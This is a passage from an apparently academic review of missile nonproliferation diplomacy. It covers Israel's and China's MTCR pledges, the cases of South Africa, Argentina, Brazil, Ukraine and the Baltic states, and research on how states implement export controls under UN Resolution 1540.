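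The conference helps to explain the waiver but does not easily explain the pledge. If Bush had cared only about keeping Israel in the talks, his officials could have left the matter alone, but they pressed Israel in September, only weeks before the conference. Bush was also willing to risk Israeli anger over loan guarantees. On 2 October, the day before the pledge, the Senate agreed to his request to postpone consideration of $10 billion in guarantees for Israel by 120 days, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, October 2, 1991*. Bush defended that delay as good for the peace talks as well, so it does not show that he was disregarding them.

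Israel's later steps also suggest that it was responding to the sanctions. It issued its export order almost two months after the waiver became public and the conference opened, when any further sale could still bring sanctions under the law. The conference probably made Washington easier to satisfy. By contrast, South Africa declared itself an adherent in 1992, but the sanctions on Armscor ran their full two years.

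### South Africa pays a higher price

Sokolski's *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993) gives an insider's account of what followed the sanctions on Armscor. State Department officials thought the sanctions were an easy decision because anti-apartheid measures already blocked most of the trade they covered. The officials had not told Bush, who was trying to persuade other countries to lift sanctions as South Africa moved towards majority rule. President F. W. de Klerk called Bush to protest, and the State Department hurriedly offered a compromise. South Africa could keep a "peaceful" space launcher under inspection if it gave up military missiles and followed the MTCR's export rules.

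Sokolski and others attacked this offer. They argued that a space launcher and a long-range missile use almost the same production line, and that a country could reprogramme one into the other within hours, too fast for inspectors to give useful warning. Sokolski had also commissioned a RAND Corporation study, which found that South Africa could not make money from launching satellites. The programme might survive only by selling rocket technology to countries such as Iran, Iraq or Libya.

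American negotiators took a harder position to Cape Town. The sanctions would stay until South Africa stopped importing missile technology and controlled its exports, and Washington would support its membership of the MTCR only if it abandoned the launcher. At dinner Botha asked what his country would get in return. Sokolski replied that it would get back the funds and the thousand or more engineers tied up in a project that was bound to lose money. The government then stopped subsidising the rocket and told the project's managers to find paying customers, but after a year they had found almost none. International Monetary Fund officials also warned that new loans would be difficult if the government funded the project. On 30 June 1993 South Africa cancelled the programme.

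Sokolski had a personal stake in this version because it credits a strategy he helped to design. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology partly relies on him, but it also cites Western diplomats who considered American pressure decisive. They disagreed with Botha, who claimed the reasons were commercial. Washington feared that a government led by the African National Congress might share the technology with old allies such as Libya and Cuba. In return for giving it up, South Africa gained access to industrialised countries' military and high-technology markets.

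South Africa kept adopting MTCR rules after the missile sanctions expired in September 1993, so sanctions relief can't explain everything it did. In May 1994 it introduced licences for all goods on the MTCR list. The following month the State Department's *Termination of the Arms Embargo on South Africa* (1994) ended the broader American arms ban. In October the two governments signed an agreement that committed South Africa to ending its missile programme and following the MTCR guidelines, though it could still bring in launchers temporarily for agreed satellite missions. The United States helped pay to destroy the pits where workers had cast the rocket motors, and committed another $500,000 to remove the buildings at a test site. South Africa joined the MTCR on 13 September 1995. Membership and access to markets better explain these last steps, because by then South Africa had little left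 to gain from sanctions relief.

Washington asked much less of Israel, which only had to restrict exports and could keep its own Jericho missiles. The United States was willing to exempt Israel from sanctions but did not secure its membership in the regime. In July 1992 Israeli defence officials complained that European countries, led by France, had blocked Israel's attempt to join, with tacit American consent.

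### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina's route was similar to South Africa's. In May 1991 it announced that it would cancel the Condor II and follow the MTCR guidelines. By February 1992 an American team was monitoring the programme's dismantling, and in April a presidential decree introduced export controls. But the regime did not invite Argentina to join until March 1993, a much longer wait than West European applicants had faced. Sokolski says American private investment and the transfer of several older jet fighters helped persuade the civilian government, which also wanted to rein in its military. Argentina had no private missile companies, which probably made the decision easier.

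The MTCR hurt Brazil by restricting its supply of rocket components. In March 1988 the Brazilian Air Force said that these restrictions would prevent it from building its VLS space launcher before 1992. Two years later the United States held up rocket casings that Brazil had sent there for heat treatment, and released them only after about three months. In June 1992, after Brazil had shown interest in the regime, the US Commerce Department acknowledged its progress but continued to refuse it dual-use goods. Members approved Brazil's entry in October 1995. Unlike South Africa, Brazil kept its launcher, which it first tried to fly in 1997. The two outcomes suggest that the conditions for membership varied by applicant rather than following a fixed rule about rockets.

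### Israel's conduct after the pledge

Evidence on Israel's later conduct is thin and mixed. Israel said in January 1992 that it would no longer cooperate with South Africa on ballistic missiles, and no later shipment to Armscor has come to light. But Israel lost this customer eighteen months after the promise took effect, when South Africa gave up its rocket. Some years later, when the MTCR had 34 members, its former chairman Carlos Sersale di Cerisano told JTA that Israel was "implementing all MTCR guidelines" without being a member. This was a diplomat's judgement after a visit, not an inspection finding. In a 2004 letter to the NSG, Israel extended its policy of unilateral adherence to cover nuclear goods.

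American officials were less satisfied with how Israel handled technology from the United States. In April 1992 the State Department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, described a "systematic and growing pattern" of illegal resales that had begun in 1983 and slowed only after his investigation started. A classified report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, cited findings in 1993 that Israel might still be selling weapons technology to third countries. Israel replied that it had given Washington appropriate guarantees, and former defence minister Moshe Arens called the concerns baseless. *Israel's Unauthorized Arms Transfers* (Clarke 1995) argues that Israel systematically evaded American re-export rules. These accusations bear on Israel's general reliability, but many concern the years before the pledge, and re-exporting American parts can break US law without breaching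 the MTCR guidelines.

No Israeli company was among those the United States sanctioned under the missile law between 1991 and 2007. This is little evidence of a clean record, because the law exempts any export that Israel itself has licensed. Washington was also reluctant to single Israel out. In 1992 the Commerce Department published a list of foreign missile projects so that American companies would know which sales needed a licence. A 1991 draft had named 38 projects, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Missiles too Dangerous to Name*, but the published list named only 21, none of them in the Middle East. The Wisconsin Project blamed pressure from Israel and other missile-building countries for the cuts.

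### What adherence is worth since 2020

The United States has since loosened its own reading of the MTCR. It first asked the other members to ease the controls on drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour. When they could not agree, it changed its own policy in 2020 (Alberque and Wright 2021, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*). In 2021 it also lifted its remaining limits on South Korea's missile development. Alberque and Wright expected such decisions to begin a wider retreat from the presumption against Category I exports. The United States did go further in 2025, allowing more case-by-case review of Category I exports to trusted partners and beginning to treat large drones more like crewed aircraft.

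These changes affect what the United States is willing to sell. The statute still exempts adherents from sanctions, so Israel's legal protection is worth as much as before. Restraint may even have become easier for Israel, which is a large drone exporter. If it applies the same looser reading, it can sell slower drones with less risk of an American complaint, although it will now face more American competition. A pledge is less attractive to a state considering one now, because that state would get the weaker terms of 1999 and might be able to buy large American drones without promising anything about its own exports.

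## 1988–2004: China's repeated missile pledges

China made eight missile pledges to Washington between March 1988 and November 2000, and the United States gave something in return for each. Israel, by comparison, made one pledge and received a standing exemption from sanctions. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, reconstructs the bargaining with China from press reports, declassified cables and interviews with American and Chinese officials. Several times, Chinese companies kept exporting in a form that the latest pledge did not clearly cover.

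### 1988: missiles for the Gulf, satellites for Chinese rockets

The first pledge concerned the Silkworm, an anti-ship cruise missile that China began supplying to Iran in late 1986. In October 1987 a Silkworm hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, and the Reagan administration suspended its easing of controls on high-technology exports to China. Chinese officials denied any sale, and Foreign Minister Wu Xueqian maintained the denial even after an American official showed him satellite photographs of Silkworms being loaded onto a ship in a Chinese port and unloaded in Iran. In March 1988 Wu announced in Washington that China had taken "strict measures" to keep such missiles from reaching Iran through the international arms market, which let China stop selling them without admitting any sale. The United States then lifted its restrictions.

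By then American officials had found out about a much larger deal, in which China secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 ballistic missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres. Poly-Technologies, a trading company run by the Chinese army's General Staff, sold the missiles, which the army was already replacing, and reportedly earned close to $3 billion. The Foreign Ministry supported the sale because it hoped Saudi Arabia would break off relations with Taiwan and recognise Beijing. Saudi Arabia did both in July 1990.

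Washington wanted China to make no more such sales, though it did not ask China to cancel this one. In September 1988 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, privately assured Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. Publicly, he promised only to "exercise restraint". Carlucci never established what range China meant by "intermediate", yet declared himself "fully satisfied". In return, the Reagan administration agreed to license American-made satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, which it had previously allowed only for European allies.

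Chinese companies had been looking for foreign launch customers since the early 1980s, with almost no success. They charged $15–30 million a launch, well below American and European prices. But they depended largely on American-made satellites, which could not leave the United States without an export licence. The US government could therefore open or close most of this market by administrative decision, at no cost to its budget.

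The offer also addressed the reason for one of China's missile programmes. The First Academy, an institute in the space ministry, had failed to find launch customers by 1984 and decided to develop a missile instead. It designed the missile, the 600-kilometre-range M-9, purely for export. Launch contracts could replace the income the institute hoped to earn from the M-9.

Launches could not easily replace a sale like that of the DF-3. Even at $30 million each, it would have taken 100 launches to bring in $3 billion, and the money would have gone to the aerospace industry, while the army had sold the DF-3s. But the DF-3 sale was a one-off deal for old stock, and launches promised a steadier income. Deng had another reason to satisfy Carlucci, who had come mainly to discuss military cooperation. The Chinese army wanted American equipment and feared that missile exports would jeopardize its access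 to it.

### 1989–1992: a promise to follow the guidelines

The assurance to Carlucci left two other sales unresolved. By mid-1988 Syria had signed a preliminary contract for the M-9 and made a down payment, and Pakistan was negotiating for the M-11, a smaller missile. It was unclear whether either missile counted as "intermediate-range", and Pakistan was in any case outside the Middle East.

After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the Bush administration stopped arms sales to China, high-level visits, and the licensing of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. In December, after two of Bush's advisers secretly visited Beijing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it had no plans to sell "medium-range" missiles to any Middle Eastern country. It didn't define that term either. Bush then waived the satellite ban for three satellites, partly because the Australian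 government had lobbied for it.

In mid-1990 American intelligence detected the delivery of an M-11 training missile and launcher to Pakistan. The United States responded in June 1991 by sanctioning two Chinese companies under its new missile law. One was the China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold satellite launches as well as missile technology. Bush also stopped new satellite licences, so the launch business was again at stake.

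Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November, on the first public visit by a senior American official since Tiananmen. After long negotiations over the text, he announced that China "intended to adhere" to the MTCR's guidelines and parameters, and that the United States understood this to cover the M-9 and the M-11. China's Foreign Ministry said that China "may consider observing" them. Washington demanded a letter, received it in February 1992 after Bush had met Premier Li Peng at the United Nations, and then lifted the sanctions. Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to include both missiles, but acknowledged in later interviews that the pledge probably hadn't covered the M-11.

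The dispute over the M-11 came from the way the MTCR measures a missile. China advertised the M-11 as able to carry 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just short of the MTCR's 300-kilometre threshold. But a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and the M-11 could exceed 300 kilometres with the 500-kilogram payload that the MTCR uses as its standard. American officials judged the missile by this capability, while Chinese officials relied on the advertised figures.

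At first China kept to the stricter reading. It cancelled the M-9 contract with Syria and, for most of 1992, did not act on its contract with Pakistan. In September Bush, who was trailing badly in the presidential election, agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters for $5.8 billion. China considered the sale a violation of a 1982 joint communiqué, in which the United States had promised to limit and gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. According to Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November.

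Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation for the F-16s, and the timing supports this. However, the missiles were likely ready to ship, and China could argue that its pledge allowed the sale. Commercial interests may also explain why China gave up the M-9 sale to Syria but completed the M-11 sale to Pakistan. The M-9 came from the First Academy, which stood to gain from satellite launches, while a different unit, Base 066, had developed the M-11. But Pakistan was a much closer ally than Syria, which may be the simpler explanation.

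### 1993–1998: from missiles to missile factories

In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on ten Chinese entities for sending M-11 components to Pakistan. The State Department thought the evidence too weak to prove that complete missiles had arrived, a finding that would have meant heavier penalties, but the CIA disagreed. China denied the allegations and threatened to reconsider its MTCR commitment.

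Within a month of imposing the sanctions, Clinton's officials offered to waive them in exchange for a firmer promise, but China did not accept. In December they approved the sale of a supercomputer to China and exempted commercial communications satellites from missile sanctions, which allowed two satellites to go to China. These concessions persuaded China to resume talks but did not produce a pledge. The talks progressed only after June 1994, when Clinton stopped making normal trade terms for China depend on its human rights record.

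In a joint statement that October, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The promise settled the argument over the M-11 and, because it was an outright ban, was slightly stricter than the MTCR guidelines. In return, the United States lifted the 1993 sanctions.

China stopped exporting complete missiles of this class, but Chinese companies began selling the means to make them. They reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints and much of the equipment for a factory at Rawalpindi that would build its own version of the M-11. They reportedly sold Iran machine tools, gyroscopes and test equipment for a missile with a range of 180 kilometres, too short for the MTCR to cover. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that some companies reportedly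 also supplied production technology for Iran's much longer-range Shahab-3 missile.

When American officials protested in 1995, Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu explained that China had accepted the MTCR's guidelines and parameters but not its annex, the control list. Without the annex, China could promise never to sell missiles and still let its companies sell guidance systems for them. Chinese officials claimed to use an internal list instead but, as Gill and Medeiros note, refused to show it to the Americans. Liu's delegation also repeated that China had never accepted the 1993 revision of the guidelines, which extended them to missiles of any range that the buyer meant to arm with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

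China made its next two pledges around presidential summits. In September 1997, a month before President Jiang Zemin visited Washington, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen privately promised to stop selling C-801 and C-802 anti-ship missiles to Iran, which had received about 150 of the 400 it had ordered. The missiles' range was too short for the MTCR to cover them, so China's earlier pledges allowed the sale. China agreed to end it over objections from the army and the arms industry. The CIA reported in 1998 that deliveries had apparently stopped. Around the Washington summit, American officials stated explicitly for the first time that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan.

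In April 1998 the Clinton administration made its largest commercial offer. It would support Chinese membership of the MTCR, let China launch more American satellites and permanently waive the Tiananmen restrictions on them. In return, China would have to adopt effective export controls and end its help to missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and other countries outside the regime. China refused. Two months later Clinton went to China and publicly repeated the assurances about Taiwan. Jiang agreed to a joint statement on South Asia in which both governments promised to prevent exports that could "in any way" assist ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons in India or Pakistan.

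Medeiros concludes that commercial incentives had little effect after 1992 because missile exports had become a political issue for Beijing, tied above all to Taiwan. China's behavior in 1998 is good evidence for this, since it turned down more launches in April and then, in June, gave Washington part of what it wanted in exchange for a statement about Taiwan. But the April offer required China to adopt a full system of controls and would have ended its missile assistance to Iran, while the June missile statement covered only South Asia and set no deadline. Access to American satellites was the main commercial reward throughout, but it was probably the main reward of any kind only until 1992.

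### November 2000: the most detailed promise

The pledge on South Asia did not last. Gary Samore, Clinton's senior adviser on non-proliferation, told Medeiros that Chinese companies began to "ramp up" their help to Pakistan's missile programmes in late 1998. Medeiros links this mainly to the collapse in relations with Washington, which reached its low point when NATO planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and mentions India's nuclear tests of May 1998 as a further motive. The tests better explain the start of the increase, which came some months before the bombing, when relations were still good after the summit. Pakistan was China's counterweight to India, and the tests made Pakistani missiles more valuable to Beijing.

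The dispute over the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade stopped missile talks until mid-2000. By then the United States could make a strong threat. American intelligence had publicly concluded in September 1999 that Pakistan had complete M-11 missiles, which exposed Chinese companies to the harsher penalties they had escaped in 1993. Washington had also suspended the processing of satellite licences in February 2000.

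On 21 November 2000 China promised not to help any country, "in any way", to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic 2000) reports that China defined these missiles by the MTCR's range and payload figures, without naming the regime. China also promised to publish a comprehensive control list "at an early date", to license exports of the listed items and to look carefully at suspicious exports that were not on the list. Less than an hour later, the State Department announced that it would resume processing satellite licences and waive the sanctions due for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. It sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian recipients, but this had little economic effect because both countries were already under other sanctions.

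Several factors contributed to this deal. A State Department official told Scoblic that the exports had reached a point where "we were going to have to do something". Republican senators wanted a law that would make sanctions on Chinese exporters mandatory. Another American official thought Beijing agreed partly to acknowledge Clinton's success in getting Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations. Kenneth Lieberthal, the senior Asia specialist on Clinton's staff, later wrote to Medeiros that by September 2000 the Chinese leadership had decided to seek good relations with whoever won the American election. American negotiators used this as leverage, warning that an unresolved missile dispute would get relations with the next administration off to a bad start.

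The promise closed most of the gaps in earlier ones, but it did not mention contracts that Chinese companies had already signed. In 2001 the United States accused the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation of sending parts for Pakistan's Shaheen missiles. China denied the shipment and argued that the promise applied only to future contracts. In September the new Bush administration imposed sanctions on the company and again stopped licensing satellites for launch on Chinese rockets.

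### Why the nuclear pledges held better

China's nuclear exports followed a different course. In the early 1980s China directly helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and sold nuclear material without safeguards to several other countries. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992. After a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges, Beijing promised in May 1996 not to help nuclear facilities outside international inspection. In 1997 it published nuclear export regulations, joined the Zangger Committee (a group of suppliers within the NPT), and agreed to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran. It added controls on dual-use nuclear goods in 1998.

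The reward for these steps was a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which the two governments had concluded in 1985 but never put into effect. It would open trade in civil nuclear technology, but only once the American president certified that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) reports that in early 1998 American officials quietly raised with Beijing a planned Chinese export of nuclear-related chemicals to Iran, and that Chinese officials investigated and cancelled it.

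In his thesis, Medeiros argues that American incentives and pressure account for much of the change in both fields, but three conditions inside China determined how far they could work: whether Chinese officials accepted the norm, whether the government could control its exporters, and what else its foreign policy required. All three were more favourable to nuclear controls than to missile controls.

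Most Chinese officials came to accept that nuclear weapons should not spread, but few accepted this about missiles, which they regarded as ordinary weapons. Sha Zukang, a leading arms control diplomat, called the missile "a rather innocent sort of weapon" that could serve defence as well as attack. Chinese writers argued that strike aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb more accurately than most missiles, and that the United States sold more such aircraft than anyone else. They also objected that a few Western countries had drawn up the MTCR in secret and then expected China to obey it.

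The government's control over missile exporters was weak. Army companies and aerospace institutes competed for the same customers, and relatives of senior leaders ran some of the firms. Deng's son-in-law, for example, managed Poly-Technologies for many years. China did not create a high-level body to approve arms exports until September 1989, and it put the body's working office in the headquarters of the General Staff, which had sold the DF-3s. Controls improved in the 1990s, but China had not published any missile regulations when Medeiros finished his thesis in 2002. China also had foreign policy reasons to export missiles despite its pledges, because the exports supported Pakistan against India and gave Beijing something to withhold when Washington armed Taiwan.

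Medeiros distinguishes changes that the United States caused from those it only hastened. He places the nuclear steps mostly among those it hastened. The missile pledges are among the few changes that Washington obtained against real resistance, and he finds that such commitments were hard to sustain.

The timing of US rewards probably mattered too, although Medeiros gives it less attention. Washington held back the nuclear agreement for more than twelve years, until a president could certify China's conduct. On missiles, it usually rewarded China as soon as China made a promise, as it did within the hour in November 2000, so China could collect the rewards before changing anything. The nuclear and missile cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the record how much of the contrast between them comes from this difference in timing.

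### Other explanations

In *Putting Reins on the Dragon*, West (2007) tests nine explanations for why China built up its export controls after 1992, three from each of three theories of international relations, and judges that the evidence supports five. The study covers export controls of every kind, so the last column of the table compares each explanation with the missile record.

| Explanation | West's verdict | Fit with the missile record |
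| --- | --- | --- |
| Joining the democracies against common threats | Rejected | Poor: China armed Pakistan to balance India |
| Weakening Taiwan by denying it strategic goods | Rejected | None: Taiwan was not a customer |
| Keeping weapons from terrorists | Supported | Possible for the list of 2002, too late for the pledges |
| Gaining technology and trade | Supported | Good for 1988–92, partial for 2000 |
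| Easing tension with the United States and Japan | Supported | Good for 1991, 1997 and 2000 as regards the United States |
| Gaining American cooperation on Taiwan | Supported | Good for 1997–98, and for the M-11 delivery of 1992 |
| Taking on the values of the democracies | Unconfirmed | Poor: opposition to the MTCR hardened in the 1990s |
| Weakening illiberal governments | Rejected | Poor: Iran and North Korea were customers |
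| Moving away from socialism | Supported | Too gradual to explain any single pledge |

Three of the five supported explanations (trade, tension and Taiwan) describe things that China wanted from Washington, so they fit Medeiros's account more than they conflict with it. The Taiwan explanation can account equally well for a promise or a breach, so it is convincing only where the dates are close, as in late 1992 and June 1998.

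West gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) as the main example of the trade motive, because the United States and others had told Beijing to bring its export controls up to international standards before it joined. But China joined in 2001 and published its missile controls in 2002, when it no longer needed them to gain entry. Either it had other reasons for publishing them, or it still wanted things Washington could withhold, such as satellite licences.

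The argument that concern about terrorism explains China's missile pledges rests on China's actions after the September 2001 attacks, when it installed new detection equipment at its borders, tightened customs checks and held joint exercises with Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan. These measures would help to stop smugglers, but they have less to do with state-owned companies that sold missile parts to governments.

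Another view gives more weight to China's concern for its image. Gill and Medeiros find good evidence for this in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 despite strong misgivings among its weapons scientists. After France finished its last tests that January, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grants in protest, and neighbouring Central Asian states had complained publicly. When China announced its own moratorium, it cited the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons. In a 2001 report, Medeiros similarly attributes China's decision to join the NPT largely to the treaty's growing support among developing countries and the easing of the Soviet-American arms race, and much less to American pressure.

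China's concern for its image explains the missile pledges less well. The pressure over exports to Iran came almost entirely from the United States, and China gave several of its assurances in private while denying the sales in public. Like the neutral states that secretly applied CoCom's controls, it could hardly gain prestige from promises it did not want to advertise. Growing membership had made the NPT more acceptable to Beijing, but it did not do the same for the MTCR. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all joined in the 1990s, while Chinese opposition hardened. By the end of the decade, some Foreign Ministry officials wanted to join so that China would look like a responsible great power, but the army and the aerospace industry opposed joining.

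China's interests gave it reasons both to keep its pledges and to break them. American officials argued in 1997 that Iranian anti-ship missiles could threaten the Persian Gulf oil that China increasingly needed, and this argument may have helped end the C-802 sales. In South Asia, China had a security interest in a well-armed Pakistan, and it kept its promises least reliably there.

### The list of 2002 and the application of 2004

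In August 2002 China published regulations on missile exports with a control list, 21 months after promising to do so. It probably acted partly because of the sanctions of September 2001, which the United States would lift only if China met several conditions, including a working system of export controls. China's own security concerns were another reason. China had a specific reward to gain, but it also went further than in any earlier deal, because a published law gives officials a basis for punishing exporters and foreign governments can compare it with the MTCR's list. In a 2003 white paper, China described the system in detail, including licences, certificates naming the final user, penalties and a "catch-all" rule for dangerous exports that are not on the list.

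China told the MTCR in September 2003 that it was willing to join, and held three rounds of talks with the regime in 2004. The members turned it down that October. West thinks China mainly wanted better access to space technology, customers for its launches and perhaps work on the International Space Station, though membership alone would not have guaranteed any of this. China may also have wanted recognition, since it was seeking a place in other regimes at the time. The NSG admitted it in 2004. A month before it joined, China signed a contract to build a second power reactor in Pakistan, whose nuclear programme did not meet the group's conditions for new sales.

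China kept its controls after the refusal, and West sees a clear decline in officially approved exports of sensitive goods since 1992. Still, the United States continued to sanction Chinese companies. In late 2003 it accused several of helping Pakistan to produce solid-fuel missiles, and in December 2005 it imposed sanctions on six Chinese entities for exporting restricted chemicals to Iran. In June 2006 the US Treasury accused China Great Wall, which sold satellite launches, of supporting Iran's missile programme. In September 2024 the State Department imposed sanctions on a Beijing research institute that it said had worked with Pakistan to obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors.

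## 1991–2023: controls spread to many states, and researchers compare them

Most of the governments that copied the regimes' lists after 1991 had much less to sell than China, which had bargained with Washington over missiles made in its own factories. Some mattered mainly because smugglers could use their ports or borders. The United States helped some of these governments build licensing systems, the European Union required its members to adopt controls, and in 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to do the same. With so many adopters, researchers could look for patterns across countries as well as study individual bargains.

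### Ukraine: American help and a place in the MTCR

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited large arms and missile factories. Jones recounts that it decided to create export controls upon independence, and it later expanded them. Also in 1991, the US Congress set up the Nunn–Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons and helped the new states with licensing and border checks. According to Peterson's *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* (2021), the US departments of State, Energy and Commerce have since offered training and expertise to poorer states more widely.

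Training made controls possible, but Ukraine also stood to gain from them. Jones and Karreth (2010), in *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls*, cite earlier research that partly attributes many post-Soviet republics' adoption of controls to the prospect of Western technology. In March 1998 Ukraine gave up a contract to supply turbines for Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station. In return, the United States agreed to civil nuclear cooperation and backed Ukraine's entry to the MTCR, which it joined later that year. The deal was bilateral, much like South Africa's, except that Ukraine kept its rocket industry.

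Ukraine had at least one serious export control failure after it joined the MTCR. In 2005 its prosecutor-general confirmed that arms dealers had smuggled 12 Kh-55 cruise missiles to Iran and six to China around 2000 and 2001. Ukraine's parliament did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2003. The smuggling may reflect a weak state more than bad faith, and the same uncertainty applies to China's exports in the 1990s.

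### Estonia and Latvia: controls as a condition of EU membership

Estonia and Latvia joined the European Union on 1 May 2004. The EU's dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state, and Jones and Karreth explain that its control list draws on the lists of all four regimes. From that day an Estonian exporter needed a licence to send a listed missile part outside the Union, even though Estonia was not in the MTCR. When the two countries declared their adherence to the MTCR about ten years later, they took on almost no new obligations.

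Their reward was EU membership, which was open to any applicant that met the conditions, so it was closer to market access than to a bilateral deal. But export controls were a tiny part of what candidates had to accept, and neither government is likely to have considered them separately.

Jones and Karreth say that the newest EU members had not brought their controls up to EU standards before they joined. They cite an assessment from 2003, which cannot cover the last months before entry. If they are right, the EU gave these states its main reward, membership, before they fully complied, as Washington often did with China. Unlike Washington, the EU keeps legal power over a state after admitting it, because the European Commission can take a member to court.

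EU rules did not close every smuggling route. Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, describes an American company that illegally sent dual-use electronics to Russia through Estonia, Finland, or both in turn. Starks also cites research on why European governments struggle to punish such trade. Some countries' laws require proof that the exporter meant to break the rules, and judges and juries may not understand the technical criteria. Customs officers can also mistake a controlled item for a similar, ordinary commercial product.

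### Resolution 1540 makes controls a duty for all

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, three days before the EU's enlargement. In a UN speech the previous September, President George W. Bush had asked all states to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction and enact strict export controls. The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures and authorise force. According to *Keeping Up with the Neighbors* (Conroy, 2016), it had used this power only once before against a general threat, in a counter-terrorism resolution after the September 2001 attacks. Some governments feared that the council might coerce states that failed to comply. Supporters, including the United States, France and Mexico, answered that invoking Chapter VII sent a serious political signal.

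The duty is broad but vague. States must have "appropriate effective" laws on the export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of the materials concerned, with criminal or civil penalties. A separate paragraph only calls on them to develop control lists and does not mention the regimes. A Security Council committee monitors progress. According to Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the committee transfers governments' reports into matrices, which break each country's duties into separate indicators so that gaps are easier to see.

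Some governments were willing to comply but lacked the staff and expertise. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (2024) concentrates on this group. Other governments doubted the purpose of the controls. In 2000 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, complained of "undue restrictions" on technology they needed for peaceful ends. Jones and Karreth observe that after 2004 this objection generally gave way to a fear that controls would slow economic growth, and that many states adopted them only in part. More than seventeen years after the resolution, over half of all countries still lacked comprehensive export control laws.

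### Do controls cost a country trade?

The State Department heard this worry so often from the governments it advised that it commissioned Jones and Karreth to test it. They took 14 countries that had passed comprehensive laws between 1997 and 2005, among them Ukraine, Israel, India, Pakistan and Singapore. For each they added up trade with the United States and with the 15 older EU members in 219 categories of advanced technology, from lasers to industrial robots. They then compared the three years before each law with the three years after it, using an equation of this form:

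ln(trade) = country baseline + β × (law in force) + other factors + error

The other factors include the size of the economy, population, the share of industry, foreign investment and trade in the previous year. The country baseline accounts for lasting differences between countries, which are very large in this sample. In 2005–07, Singapore's trade per person was more than 400 times Pakistan's. A negative β would mean trade fell once the law was in force.

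Jones and Karreth found no statistically significant fall in imports or exports, and a significant rise in imports of advanced technology from the older EU members. They suggest that EU governments may have granted more licences to buyers in countries with controls, which is what a state seeking market access would hope for.

But the study measures what happened after governments passed the laws, which may not be why they passed them. Technology trade was growing worldwide, and because every country in the sample adopted controls, the study can't compare their trade with that of non-adopters. A government might also pass a law when it expects its high-technology industry to grow, and a fixed baseline can't correct for that. With so few countries and years, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trade. Some laws may also have gone unenforced, since the researchers recorded only when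 each country enacted its law.

The result still counts against the claim that controls are bound to ruin a developing economy. But the State Department stood to benefit from this finding because it wanted to persuade more countries to adopt controls.

### What predicts implementation

Scholars of treaty compliance disagree about why states fall short. Some think states mostly lack money, staff, time or clear instructions, while others think governments comply when the benefits and outside pressure outweigh the drawbacks. The 2011 article *Complying by Denying*, by Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, applied this debate to export controls and treated state capacity as a leading explanation.

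The broadest test is a 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?*, which covers every UN member from 2006 to 2015. States had implemented fewer than half of the duties the UN committee tracks. Regressions on the yearly data support both schools. States tended to have implemented more if they were richer, received more foreign aid, or had security interests at stake, relevant industries or busy transit ports. Fuller implementation was also associated with membership of a supplier regime and, more surprisingly, with membership of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had objected to the regimes' restrictions.

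These correlations compare states that already differed before the resolution. Regime members already had controls in 2004, so their high scores may not result from the resolution. The data begin two years after it was adopted, too late to show where each country started. The dissertation concludes that the world is safer because the states that matter most for proliferation have implemented more of their relevant duties than the average country. That comparison does not show that the resolution improved their controls.

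Neighbours seem to matter as well. Conroy mainly tested whether states that respect the law at home also keep their international obligations. The data were scores for 176 countries in 2012 and 2014 from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index of nuclear security, including a separate score for Resolution 1540. Conroy measured respect for law by the share of a country's money that people keep in forms other than cash and current accounts, on the theory that they do this only where they trust courts to enforce contracts. This measure predicted a country's overall score but not its implementation of Resolution 1540, while compliance elsewhere in the region predicted both.

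This fits diffusion, in which governments copy their neighbours, and the 2019 dissertation found a similar regional pattern. But neighbours often face the same outside pressure. Estonia and Latvia would look like imitators in such data, though both adopted the EU's rules because they were joining it. The Resolution 1540 score also counts reporting to the UN, which is much easier than inspecting cargo.

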